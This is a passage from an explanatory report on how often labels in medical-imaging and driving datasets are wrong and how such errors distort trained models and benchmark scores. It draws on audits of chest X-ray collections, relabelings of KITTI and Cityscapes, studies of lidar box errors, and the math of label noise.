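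Many of the tests were also weak. About a quarter of the papers relied on a single expert for the reference standard. Of the 21 that used several experts, only three examined how well those experts agreed. In about 40% of the papers, the crowd's task differed from the one the experts had done, often because the researchers had simplified it. Simplifying can be good design. One team was able to crowdsource the assessment of emphysema, a form of lung damage, by asking which of two images looked more like a third. But when the tasks differ, it is harder to interpret a claim that the crowd was as good as experts.

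The one clear failure in the survey was an attempt to crowdsource the counting of mitotic figures, which are dividing cells. Pathologists count them in tumor tissue to judge how fast a cancer is growing. The researchers concluded that handing the whole job to a crowd was very difficult and perhaps impossible.

Objects that need no diagnosis are among the easiest things to label. For *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023), two data scientists without medical training marked tubes on chest X-rays. On PadChest, a Spanish collection, their labels matched the existing ones with a kappa of 0.91 for breathing tubes inserted through the neck and 0.72 for chest drains. Agreement was only moderate for feeding tubes and for breathing tubes inserted through the mouth or nose. Software had extracted most of the existing labels from reports,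 so some of the mismatches may come from errors in those labels. The two annotators had studied medical tutorials first, which a worker paid by the task has little reason to do.

### Report-mined labels checked against the X-ray

Software that labels X-rays from their reports doesn't use the images, so the obvious way to test the labels is to have a radiologist look at the images. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner took 50 random X-rays for each label in the NIH collection, also called ChestX-ray14, and checked only whether that label was right.

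How often a label counts as wrong depends on how strict the reader is, so the review used two rules. Under the permissive rule, a label passed if the image could plausibly show the finding. The stricter rule was closer to what a radiologist would report in practice. The last column gives the figure that the collection's creators published for their software, which they tested on a different set of X-rays.

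| Label | Right, permissive rule | Right, clinical rule | Creators' figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernia | 94% | 78% | – |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Pleural thickening | 84% | 52% | – |
| Consolidation | 80% | 66% | – |
| Partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| Nodule | 76% | 64% | 96% |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 76% | 40% | – |
| Normal | 76% | 62% | 87% |
| Fluid around the lungs (effusion) | 74% | 70% | 93% |
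| Enlarged heart | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Infiltration | 66% | 36% | 74% |
| Mass | 64% | 46% | 75% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Fibrosis | 46% | 26% | – |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | – |

With 50 images per label, a measured 70% is compatible with a true value between about 56% and 81%, so the exact order of the middle rows means little. The gap between the two rules matters more. For edema, the share of correct labels falls from 76% to 40% when the only change is how sure the reader has to be.

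The emphysema labels failed because the word can mean either damaged lung tissue or air trapped under the skin, and 86% of the labeled X-rays showed air under the skin. Only 60% of the pneumothorax labels were right among X-rays without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. The pneumothorax labels look good overall, but 80% of the positive cases had a drain, and in many of these the lung no longer looked collapsed.

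Oakden-Rayner also checked MURA, a collection of 40,561 X-ray images of arms, hands and shoulders from Stanford. Its labels came from radiologists, who marked each examination "normal" or "abnormal" while reading it for the patient, rather than from text. Oakden-Rayner relabeled 714 examinations without looking at the original labels. The radiologists had marked 92% of the fractures as abnormal, 85% of the cases with implanted hardware, and only 60% of those with worn joints. Nobody had defined "abnormal", and a radiologist may well regard some wear in an older patient's wrist as normal.

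The review gives the MURA labels an overall sensitivity of 80% and specificity (the share of normal cases labeled normal) of 75%. The figures for the separate body parts imply a sensitivity nearer 76% and a specificity nearer 81%, so the published totals may have been swapped. The shoulder labels were unusual in that about a third of the cases Oakden-Rayner considered normal were labeled "abnormal", mostly for no visible reason. The review compares one radiologist's judgment with another's, and Oakden-Rayner had only the images.

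### Later checks of public chest X-ray labels

Other reviewers of the NIH and CheXpert labels have also found many errors, but they disagree on which collection is worse. In *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, three doctors who were not radiologists each judged the labels of 100 X-rays from each collection. They considered 65% to 84% of the NIH labels and 61% to 77% of the CheXpert labels correct, and two of the three rated NIH higher. A radiologist judged 200 X-rays from each collection twice, and considered 77% to 81% of the CheXpert labels correct, compared with 65% to 67.5% of the NIH labels.

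Cheplygina and colleagues compared the NIH labels with several sets of labels that experts later assigned to some of the same images. Apart from one set that the NIH released alongside its own labels, agreement was moderate at best. For pneumonia, emphysema, edema, pleural thickening, consolidation and fibrosis, agreement was slight or absent.

The harshest verdict came in 2025. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, two radiologists each checked 120 X-rays from CheXpert and 120 from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital that uses the same labeling program. There were 20 X-rays for each label. Each cell shows how often the first and the second radiologist accepted the label:

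| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85% / 80% | 85% / 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80% / 95% | 50% / 65% |
| Effusion | 55% / 70% | 70% / 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45% / 40% | 35% / 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30% / 40% | 20% / 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15% / 30% | 30% / 40% |

The radiologists accepted between 49% and 59% of the labels overall, but these figures don't give the error rate of either collection, because the sample contained equal numbers of common and rare labels. The last row probably overstates the errors, because the researchers had renamed the original label, "lung lesion", to the narrower "lung cancer". A radiologist who sees a harmless nodule would accept "lung lesion" but reject "lung cancer". The two radiologists disagreed on about a fifth of the images, usually because one accepted the label and the other saw nothing or could not make out the finding.

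The researchers then read the original reports for the disputed images. In CheXpert, the report supported the radiologists against the label in 64 of 70 cases, so they blame the software, especially its handling of negation. In its own test on 1,000 reports, the program scored 0.98 for recognizing that a report denied a pneumothorax, but even with a score that high, a large share of its positive labels can be wrong if the finding is rare. For example, if 970 of 1,000 reports deny a pneumothorax and 20 describe one, a program that misreads only 2% of the denials as positive adds about 19 false labels to the 20 correct ones, so about half of its "pneumothorax" labels are wrong.

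Disagreement between labeling programs suggests that a program's accuracy at one hospital is a poor guide to its accuracy at another. *CheXbert*, the neural network that succeeded CheXpert's rules, labels the same reports, so where the two differ, at least one has mislabeled the report. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* reports that their disagreement rate for an enlarged heart was 39.1% on MIMIC-CXR but 13.7% on X-rays from US veterans' hospitals.

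One exception is *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, which compared report-mined labels for 1,344 NIH X-rays with the majority vote of three radiologists and found 96.95% agreement, with a kappa of 0.94. The radiologists agreed with one another on about 95%. The labels recorded only whether an X-ray was abnormal, which is easier to determine than what is wrong with it. A program that writes "pneumonia" where a radiologist sees an effusion is counted as correct. The kappa also implies that chance agreement was about 50%, so the sample must have been split fairly evenly between normal and abnormal images, which avoids the problem with rare findings.

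### How often experts disagree

All of these audits rely on radiologists' judgment, but radiologists also disagree with one another. Their disagreement is unusually easy to see in CheXpert's test set, because eight radiologists labeled the same 500 examinations for 14 findings. According to AuntMinnie's *Stanford launches huge dataset of chest x-rays for AI* (2019), they chose among "present", "uncertain likely", "uncertain unlikely" and "absent", and the developers merged the first two answers into "positive" and the last two into "negative". The developers used the majority vote of five radiologists as the reference standard and the other three radiologists as a benchmark for human performance.

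The merging exaggerates some disagreements. If two radiologists are both unsure about a faint shadow, but one leans toward yes and the other toward no, their merged labels are opposite.

Abdalla and Fine (2023), in *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, examined how much the reference labels depended on which five radiologists supplied them. Eight people can form 56 panels of five, so the researchers simulated other panels and compared the resulting labels. The catalog entry for the data, *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko, 2019), reports agreement above 90% for pneumothorax and for devices such as tubes and pacemakers, but low agreement for pneumonia and consolidation.

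Even the high agreement figures are somewhat inflated. Any two panels of five drawn from eight people share at least two members, so they agree more than independent panels would. And raw agreement always looks high for uncommon findings.

Radiologists who agree may also have all missed the same finding. *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* (Steiner and Shetty, 2019) describes a Google project in which panels of three radiologists settled their differences in anonymous online discussions. These discussions often brought out difficult findings that only one of the three had noticed at first, and that a majority vote would have removed. Four other radiologists then read the same images alone. They found about 79% of the pneumothoraces that the panels had identified in the NIH images, but only 52% of those in images from a group of Indian hospitals.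 Because the same four people read both sets, the difference must come from the images, and Steiner and Shetty conclude that the Indian set contained harder cases.

Some of the disagreement comes from a single radiologist giving different answers for the same image. In *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, six radiologists labeled 100 chest X-rays twice. The study used a version of kappa that, for a yes-or-no label, equals twice the observed agreement minus one. Kappa ranged from 0.12 to 1 between two radiologists, depending on the label and the pair, and from 0.26 to 1 between one radiologist's two attempts. In the worst cases, two radiologists gave the same answer 56% of the time, and one radiologist repeated their own answer 63% of the time. Agreement was higher for labels that describe what is visible than for labels that interpret it, and the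 less experienced radiologists had particular trouble with specific interpretations.

### Cells under the microscope and clinical text

Experts disagree more when they have to find the objects as well as name them. *CytoCrowd* (Si, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents 446 microscope images of cells that four pathologists, each with more than ten years' experience, annotated separately. They drew boxes around the cells of interest and assigned each to one of 34 categories. A fifth, more senior pathologist then reviewed all 14,579 boxes and produced a final set of 6,402 objects.

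Only 11% of the cells had a box from all four pathologists, and 35% had a box from just one. The average pathologist drew 3,645 boxes, equal to 57% of the 6,402 objects that the senior colleague accepted. Even if every box was correct, the average pathologist missed roughly 43% or more of those objects.

The true figure could be higher, because the senior pathologist worked from the others' boxes and may have missed cells that all four overlooked. It could also be lower, since the final set depends on one person's judgment of which cells matter. Si and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using biopsy results as a reference in future work.

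When the pathologists found the same cell, they mostly agreed on its category. A simple majority vote matched the senior pathologist's category for 90.3% of the correctly located cells, slightly better than the Dawid-Skene method at 89.3%. These scores leave out the cells that the combined boxes failed to locate, and the experts disagreed most about location.

Expert labels on medical text, which are used to test language models, also contain errors. *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition* rechecked 200 Japanese case reports in which experts had marked clinical terms, and found that 8 of them (4%) had at least one label that needed correcting. Most of the errors were missed terms or slightly wrong term boundaries, and few were completely wrong concepts. The low rate is plausible because the evidence for the labels is in the text itself.

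### Which findings attract errors, and in which direction

Labels are most reliable for things with a definite shape, such as tubes, implants and fractures. They are least reliable for faint findings, such as a small pneumothorax, and for findings that require interpreting a shadow instead of describing it. Pneumonia, consolidation and "infiltration" can look alike on an X-ray, and Oakden-Rayner notes that radiologists can rarely tell them apart without clinical information.

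Whether labels miss findings or add false ones depends on who or what made them. Report-mining software adds false findings when it misinterprets a negation or confuses two meanings of a word. It also misses findings that the doctor considered old or unimportant, which is why so many enlarged hearts were missing from the CheXpert report labels. For people who look at images, omissions are the bigger problem when the finding is small, as they were for the Google radiologists and the pathologists. People also raise false alarms. The average ultrasound expert saw B-lines on about one in twelve of the clips that had none.

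Voting changes this mix of errors. In the ultrasound study, the average expert made about 12 errors on the normal clips and 13 on those with discrete B-lines, while the crowd's vote produced 1 and 18. The false alarms on normal clips were mostly isolated mistakes, which voting removes. On the clips with discrete B-lines, enough people made the same mistakes that they remained after the vote. A dataset labeled by a crowd may therefore be very accurate for healthy patients and poor for mild disease.

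Published audits are better at detecting false labels than missing ones, because reviewers usually start from labeled images. For example, a collection of 100,000 X-rays might include 2,000 with a certain label, 70% of them labeled correctly. A reviewer who read 50 of the labeled X-rays would find about 15 errors. If 1% of the other 98,000 X-rays also show the finding, the labels miss 980 cases, or 41% of all the real ones. Yet a reviewer who read 50 of the unlabeled X-rays would more likely than not find none of these cases. Oakden-Rayner came across many unlabeled hernias while browsing, although hernia had the best score in the review.

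Even rereading every X-ray would leave many pneumonia labels in doubt. Cheplygina and colleagues point out that the diagnosis usually rests on information that is not in the X-ray. A panel of radiologists who see only the image can therefore agree on a label without establishing whether the patient had the disease.

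## How often driving labels are wrong

The main difficulty in counting errors in driving labels is deciding which objects a dataset should include. In KITTI, a collection of German street scenes, the number of missing boxes ranges from 1% to 57% of the number of existing ones, depending on that decision. Once it is made, errors should be easier to count than in chest X-rays, because most people can tell whether a photograph shows a car, while many X-rays don't contain enough information to tell whether a patient has pneumonia.

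### Four datasets labeled again

Penquitt and colleagues relabeled KITTI and Cityscapes, along with two collections of everyday photographs, COCO and Pascal VOC. They used the search, box and class tasks described earlier. Each box received at least eleven answers about its class, and they kept the box if more than half of the answers named the same class. Three experts then estimated how complete the old and new labels were by counting every visible object in 500 or 600 images per dataset.

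| | Original boxes | New boxes | Change | Visible objects missing from original labels | Visible objects missing from new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | +60.0% | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | +5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | +40.0% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | +8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% |

The total change for Cityscapes is small because larger increases and decreases in individual classes partly cancel out. In its 500 validation images, the number of bicycles rose from 1,175 to 1,872, while the number of cars fell from 4,667 to 4,074. The researchers attribute the decreases to their rule for keeping boxes, which removed objects that too few annotators recognized.

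The new labels are better, but they still miss more than one in ten visible objects in KITTI. Of the original boxes, 849 had no counterpart among the new ones, and a manual review accepted 594 of these as real objects. Adding those 594 lowered the share of missing objects to 10.6%. The reviewers rejected the other 255, which suggests that less than 1% of KITTI's original boxes mark no real object.

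To sort the errors, Penquitt and colleagues compared each new box with the original ones. They counted an object as missing if no original box overlapped its new box by more than 0.1, and as misplaced if the overlap was between 0.1 and 0.5. If the boxes overlapped by more than 0.7 but had different classes, they counted the object as misclassified. They did this once for all objects and once for those at least 40 pixels tall whose class had a probability of at least 80%. Each cell gives the broad count first and the strict count second, as a percentage of all original boxes:

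| | Missing | Misplaced | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 57.4 / 2.4 | 18.1 / 5.5 | 2.6 / 1.2 |
| Cityscapes | 8.4 / 3.6 | 3.8 / 2.1 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| COCO | 44.1 / 7.3 | 21.0 / 9.5 | 0.7 / 0.3 |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6 / 2.4 | 7.0 / 4.1 | 0.2 / 0.1 |

On the broad count, missing boxes are the most common error in all four datasets. On the strict count, misplaced boxes outnumber missing ones in every dataset except Cityscapes, and the Cityscapes result is partly due to the method. For the training images, annotators saw the original boxes and only had to add boxes for objects that lacked one, so they had little chance to reveal badly drawn boxes. They labeled the validation images from scratch, and the broad count there was 1,242 missing boxes and 1,255 misplaced ones.

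Some of the "misplaced" boxes are probably omissions, too. Suppose one parked car partly hides another and only the front car has a box. If the correct box for the rear car overlaps the front car's box by 0.3, the comparison counts the rear car as having a misplaced box, although nobody labeled it. Penquitt and colleagues acknowledge that no threshold separates the two errors perfectly.

Wrong classes are rarer. An expert checked 200 random original labels from each dataset and found that the class was certainly wrong for 5 in KITTI and 3 in Cityscapes. The new labels had about as many serious class errors as the old ones, so the extra work mainly helped find objects.

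### Which unlabeled objects count as errors

KITTI's creators marked some parts of their images as "don't care" regions and did not label the objects there, for example because they were too far away for the laser scanner. Penquitt and colleagues labeled these regions like the rest of the image. The table shows how the number of missing boxes depends on whether these regions are included, on the size of the object and on how sure the annotators were of its class. The percentages are again shares of all 39,597 original boxes.

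| Minimum height | Whole image, probability at least 50% | Whole image, at least 80% | Outside "don't care" regions, at least 50% | Outside "don't care" regions, at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22,710 (57.4%) | 13,105 (33.1%) | 6,650 (16.8%) | 3,241 (8.2%) |
| 25 pixels | 4,530 (11.4%) | 3,502 (8.8%) | 1,865 (4.7%) | 1,287 (3.3%) |
| 40 pixels | 1,179 (3.0%) | 961 (2.4%) | 545 (1.4%) | 397 (1.0%) |

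About 71% of the missing boxes are in "don't care" regions. Leaving those objects out was deliberate, and it does no harm if developers exclude the regions from training and testing. If they overlook the markings, the training program treats some 16,000 objects as background.

The size limit is harder to justify as a way to select the objects that matter. In KITTI's images, an adult is about 40 pixels tall at 30 meters, a distance that a car traveling at 50 km/h covers in just over two seconds. A 40-pixel limit therefore leaves out many people whom a driving system needs to notice. It also makes the error rate look too low, because the 2.4% is the ratio of large missing objects to original boxes of every size. Annotators must have missed a higher share of the large objects.

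Labeling conventions also affect Cityscapes. Its creators sometimes gave a row of parked bicycles a single group label, and the comparison excludes group labels. Some of the additional bicycles were therefore already labeled as part of a group but had no individual boxes. COCO has similar group boxes for crowds and for things like fruit in a bowl.

In a separate check, *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) corrected 97 KITTI images by hand, adding 430 boxes to the original 566 and removing 41. All but five of the new boxes were for cars, mostly distant, largely hidden or cut off by the edge of the image. The study also adjusted 494 existing boxes to fit the visible part of the object better. The sample is too small to give an error rate for all of KITTI, but it confirms that omissions are common and suggests that KITTI's annotators drew boxes by a different convention. *From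 Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) had earlier found label errors among KITTI's pedestrians too.

### Who made the original labels

Crowdsourcing alone doesn't explain the differences between the datasets. COCO's creators used Mechanical Turk, KITTI's hired annotators, Cityscapes' had the labels drawn in-house, and Pascal VOC's organizers brought annotators together in supervised sessions. Relabeling added a great many boxes to both COCO and KITTI, and the replacement labels, which are much more complete, came mainly from a crowd. How thoroughly annotators search and which objects they are supposed to leave out probably matter more than who employs them.

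Some older driving data was worse. Roboflow (2020), a company that makes tools for image recognition, checked 15,000 images that the online school Udacity had released for an open-source self-driving car. It found problems in 4,986 of them, or 33%. Thousands of vehicles, hundreds of pedestrians and dozens of cyclists had no box, and 217 images had no labels despite showing vehicles, pedestrians or street lights. Some boxes were duplicates, far too large, or drawn around nothing.

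The 33% is the share of images with at least one problem, so it isn't comparable with the rates for KITTI. If every image showed ten objects and annotators had a 4% chance of missing each one, about a third of the images would have a missing label. Roboflow gave only rough counts of the missing boxes ("thousands", "hundreds" and "dozens"), so the error rate per object is unknown.

### Detector scores on the new labels

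Penquitt and colleagues scored six object detectors against both sets of labels, using only new boxes with a class probability of at least 80%. RT-DETR, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN had trained on each dataset's original labels. The other three are "open-vocabulary" detectors, which take the names of the classes as text and had no training on these particular labels. The table gives average precision (AP) on a scale of 0 to 100:

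| Detector | KITTI, original labels | KITTI, new labels | Cityscapes, original labels | Cityscapes, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | 78.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 | 42.5 |
| YOLOv8 | 74.7 | 26.7 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 | 35.9 | 41.0 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 | 34.2 | 43.8 |
| YOLO-World | 19.9 | 24.4 | 24.1 | 30.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 9.3 | 9.6 | 11.6 | 13.8 |

On KITTI, the scores moved in opposite directions because the detectors had learned to mark different objects. Grounding DINO drew boxes around some distant cars that had no label, and these false positives became correct detections under the new labels. RT-DETR had learned from the original labels to leave such cars out, and they now count as misses.

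Missing labels explain only part of the fall. A detector that reproduced KITTI's original validation labels exactly would find 5,819 of the 10,357 cars in the new labels and 40 of the 229 sitting people. Averaged over the seven classes, it would find about 60% of the objects with no false alarms, so its AP would be about 60. RT-DETR scored only 23.4 against the full set of new labels.

Few large objects were missing from the original labels, yet RT-DETR's score for them fell from 80.2 to 44.4, while Grounding DINO's rose from 36.2 to 67.5. So the two sets of labels must also differ in where they put the edges of a box or in how they define the classes. For example, under the rules that Penquitt and colleagues inferred for KITTI, buses count as trucks, which may be one reason the number of trucks nearly doubled.

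Penquitt and colleagues conclude that the trained detectors had overfitted to the original labels and would do poorly at the real task. This is partly right, since a driving system should notice distant cars. But some of the 51 points that RT-DETR lost reflect a change in labeling convention, and detectors retrained on the new labels do much worse on the old ones. The drop is therefore a poor measure of how many objects RT-DETR would miss on a road.

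With the new labels, detector rankings changed less on everyday photographs than on street scenes. On COCO and Pascal VOC, only detectors with neighboring ranks changed places. On KITTI, Grounding DINO rose from fourth place to first, and on Cityscapes it rose from fourth to second while RT-DETR dropped from first to third. Penquitt and colleagues call the rankings "largely stable", which overstates their stability on the two driving datasets. A developer who used the original KITTI labels to choose between a trained detector and an open-vocabulary one would have made the opposite choice with the new labels.

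### Errors in lidar data

Many self-driving cars also carry lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances by timing reflected pulses. The scanner produces a cloud of points, and annotators draw a three-dimensional box around the points that belong to each object. Nobody seems to have published an overall rate of missing boxes for nuScenes or the Waymo Open Dataset, two widely used newer datasets, but some partial measurements exist.

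*LMD* (2023) ran a lidar detector on nuScenes and reviewed 100 random detections that were false according to the labels. In 3 cases, the detector was right and the label was missing or wrong. For KITTI, the figure was between 20 and 27. These numbers may be slightly low because the reviewers did not count unclear cases. They suggest that nuScenes has more complete labels than KITTI, but they are not error rates for the datasets, because they depend on how many real mistakes the detector makes.

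*An Experimental Study of SOTA LiDAR Segmentation Models* (2025) reports a higher figure for nuScenes, with wrong labels on at least 5.69% of the lidar points in the validation data. This figure is less informative because the paper's table appears to count points by their position, mainly those more than 50 meters from the car, and not by whether a reviewer found the label wrong.

*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains that nuScenes scoring ignores labeled objects from which neither lidar nor radar received a reflection, so a detector isn't penalized for missing them. This is reasonable for a system that relies on those sensors, but the scores provide little information about performance on the objects that are hardest to sense.

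The evidence for Waymo concerns box placement. Three additional annotators relabeled five sequences, and *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021) compared their boxes with the released ones. The average overlap was about 81% in three dimensions and 88% seen from above. Sliding the box of a 4.8-meter-long car forward about 30 centimeters would also give an overlap of 88%.

Part of this disagreement comes from the test. *DetZero* (2023) points out that the additional annotators worked from single frames, while the released labels drew on many. A car that shows only its rear bumper in one frame may show its full length a second later. The 81% therefore probably understates how well two annotators would agree if both had the whole sequence.

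Lidar labels can also be wrong because the object was moving. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, explain that a rotating scanner typically takes a tenth of a second to cover its surroundings. In that time, a car on a highway moves about 3 meters. The car's box should mark where it was at one reference time, but annotators fit the box to points that the scanner may have recorded slightly earlier or later.

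They corrected the boxes with a program that looks for a physically plausible path through the points, after allowing for when the scanner recorded each one. They applied it to ten sequences each from Argoverse 2, MAN TruckScenes (recorded from trucks) and a private dataset. The original boxes were up to 2.5 meters from their corrected positions, but most errors were much smaller. The standard deviation of the error along the direction of travel was about 0.45 meters in Argoverse 2 and 0.85 in MAN TruckScenes.

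The corrected positions are estimates, so some of the difference may be the program's error. But the differences were largest along the direction of travel and grew with speed, as they should if the explanation is right. Boxes in Argoverse 2 tended to be too far forward and those in the other two datasets too far back, which fits the timing of their scans. Asking more annotators wouldn't help, because they would all fit their boxes to the same displaced points.

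To see how much such errors could matter, Justo Miro and colleagues added random errors of this size to Argoverse 2's validation labels. One detector's AP fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a drop larger than its 2.3-point lead over an earlier detector. The real effect is probably smaller, because the researchers measured the errors in the ten fastest sequences but applied them to the whole validation set.

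### Commercial vendors and private data

Professional labeling firms also leave objects out. In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) examined 46 lidar scenes that the ride-hailing company Lyft had released and a leading commercial vendor had labeled. They found errors in 32 of the scenes. Some of the unlabeled vehicles were moving and less than 20 meters from the car. As with the Udacity images, the figure counts scenes with at least one error. Kang and colleagues stopped counting individual boxes because there were so many errors.

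They also had access to private data from a research organization that develops self-driving cars. In one 15-second scene, an exhaustive check found 24 objects that the vendor had missed throughout. That scene had already failed an audit, so it was probably worse than average. The organization employed expert auditors but could not afford to have them check everything. Even when it did audit another scene, it at first missed a motorcycle that passed close to the car and was visible for less than a second.

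These partial findings are nearly all the public evidence about private data. Justo Miro and colleagues measured the position of boxes in ten private sequences but did not count the objects that lacked boxes. The interviews by Saeeda and colleagues give no error rates. Private labels could be better than public ones because companies can audit them and pay for corrections, or worse because outsiders never check them. Outsiders can't tell which without published audits of random samples.

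### Which objects get wrong labels

Annotators mostly miss objects that are hard to see. Only a fifth of KITTI's missing boxes are at least 25 pixels tall, and only 5% are at least 40. In Cityscapes, 47% are at least 40 pixels tall, but its images have a much higher resolution, so a person nearly 100 meters away can span 40 pixels. Penquitt and colleagues say the added labels are mainly for objects that are small, partly hidden or densely packed. In KITTI, labels for sitting people had the largest relative increase, from 222 to 1,030.

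This is instance-dependent noise. A model trained on such labels gets reliable examples of nearby cars in full view, but many distant or half-hidden cars appear in its training data as background. Some street labels err in the other direction. Among 39 wrong KITTI labels shown to persist after filtering, *AutoVDC* (2025) describes boxes for objects that are almost completely hidden. These objects may appear in the lidar data, but a model that receives only the camera image has nothing to learn from.

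Errors in recorded sequences are also linked across frames. Kang and colleagues found many objects that annotators had missed for as long as they were visible, but only one that had a box in some frames and not in another. If an annotator overlooks a parked car, its box may be missing from a hundred consecutive frames. A few mistakes can therefore cause many missing boxes, and adding more frames of the same street does not average them out.

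Distance only partly predicts where the errors are. The motorcycle that the auditors missed was close to the car, but other vehicles hid it most of the time. In the lidar sequences that Justo Miro and colleagues corrected, boxes for nearby objects were as badly placed as those for distant ones, and the fastest objects had the largest errors.

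## How wrong labels change a trained model and its test score

A model trained on many similar images learns how often they carry a given label. If annotators miss some pedestrians or collapsed lungs, the model's estimates will be too low, by an amount that is simple to calculate.

### The probabilities a model learns

Take the question of whether an X-ray shows a pneumothorax. Let p be the true probability that an X-ray with a certain appearance shows one. Let a be the share of real cases that the annotators miss, and b the share of the other films that they wrongly mark as positive. A film can get a positive label in two ways. Either it shows a pneumothorax and the annotators noticed it, which has probability (1 − a) × p, or it shows none and they marked it anyway, which has probability b × (1 − p). Together:

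probability of a positive label = (1 − a) × p + b × (1 − p) = b + (1 − a − b) × p

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a general version of the formula in which a and b may differ from image to image. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives the same formula for a whole family of training methods. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for the share of positive labels in a dataset, but it applies to each image. A model that matches the frequency of the labels without memorizing individual ones outputs the probability given by this formula instead of p.

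Suppose that annotators miss 30% of real cases and raise no false alarms, so a = 0.3 and b = 0. The model then learns 0.7 × p:

| True probability | Model's output |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 60% | 42% |
| 71.4% | 50% |
| 100% | 70% |

The model understates every risk by 30%. If the software raises an alarm when the output exceeds 50%, the true probability must be above 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%, to trigger it. A patient with a 60% chance of a pneumothorax gets no alarm. More films with the same kind of labels would not help, because the model already matches those labels.

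The model multiplies every probability by the same factor, so the order of the films stays the same. A developer who knows the two error rates can therefore lower the threshold to 35% and recover the right decisions. Without those rates, the developer may never notice the problem, because the area under the ROC curve, a common score for medical models, measures only how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

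False alarms distort low probabilities more. With a = 0 and b = 0.05, the model outputs about 6% for a film whose true probability is 1%.

Symmetric noise doesn't move the 50% threshold. If annotators get 20% of both classes wrong, the model's output is 0.2 + 0.6 × p, where p is the true probability, so the output is 50% when p is 50%. Other estimates move toward 50%, so 90% becomes 74% and 10% becomes 26%. In screening, doctors may want to follow up anyone with a risk above 10%, but the model's output never falls below 20%, so that threshold would flag everybody.

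No single correction works when the miss rate depends on the image. The annotator in the first section missed 2% of large pneumothoraces and 38% of small ones. Ignoring false alarms, a model trained on such labels learns to output 0.98 times the true probability for films that suggest a large pneumothorax and 0.62 times the true probability for films that suggest a small one. A film with a 70% chance of a small pneumothorax gets 43%, while one with a 50% chance of a large one gets 49%, so the model ranks the less likely case higher. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 31% would fix the decisions on small pneumothoraces, but the software would then raise an alarm for a large one at a true probability of only 32%.

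Some image-dependent noise is less harmful. Menon and colleagues prove that the 50% threshold remains correct if, for each image, a miss and a false alarm would be equally likely and each would have a probability below 50%. They tested this kind of noise on handwritten sixes and sevens, with most of the errors on digits that are hard to tell apart. A linear model trained with 16% of the labels flipped was still right 98.7% of the time. Annotators who guess at ambiguous images may produce errors like these, but those who overlook small objects don't, because they make many more misses than false alarms.

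### Missing boxes in detector training

A miss is an object without a box, and its effect is easy to trace because of how detectors train. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, first proposes regions of the image that may contain an object and then classifies them. Training uses an overlap threshold to determine which regions are correct, much as in scoring. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018) explains that any region below the threshold counts as background.

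Suppose nobody drew a box around a man behind a parked van. The detector proposes a region around him and gives it a 90% probability of being a pedestrian and a 10% probability of being background. Because the man has no box, the training program treats background as the right answer. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the detector gave to that answer, here −ln(0.1) = 2.3. If the detector had given the man only a 10% probability of being a pedestrian, the penalty would have been −ln(0.9) = 0.1. The program therefore adjusts the detector so that it is less likely to find him or people who look like him.

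When a pedestrian is left unlabeled, the detector is wrongly penalized for finding him and also loses him as a training example. According to *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection*, the lost examples are the main harm in the stage that proposes regions, where most of the background really is empty. The false penalties do more harm in the classification stage, which concentrates on promising regions, because these include many of the unlabeled objects. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss*, describe two-stage detectors as more robust to missing boxes than faster one-stage detectors.

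In *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, Yang, Liang and Carin (2020) separated the effect of having fewer boxes from the effect of labeling objects as background. They deleted boxes at random from Pascal VOC and COCO and trained Faster R-CNN on what was left. They then compared this with deleting entire images until the same number of boxes remained. The detector did better with fewer, fully labeled images, even though the number of boxes was the same. Treating unlabeled regions as unknown instead of as background during training recovered part of the performance lost to the scattered deletions. Both results suggest that false background labels do harm beyond the loss of boxes. An annotation team running out of money should therefore finish the images it has started before opening new ones.

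Medical images can also have missing labels. Yang and colleagues show a CT scan from the DeepLesion collection in which one finding has a box but two nodules have none. A detector that finds all three is penalized for each of the two nodules without a box.

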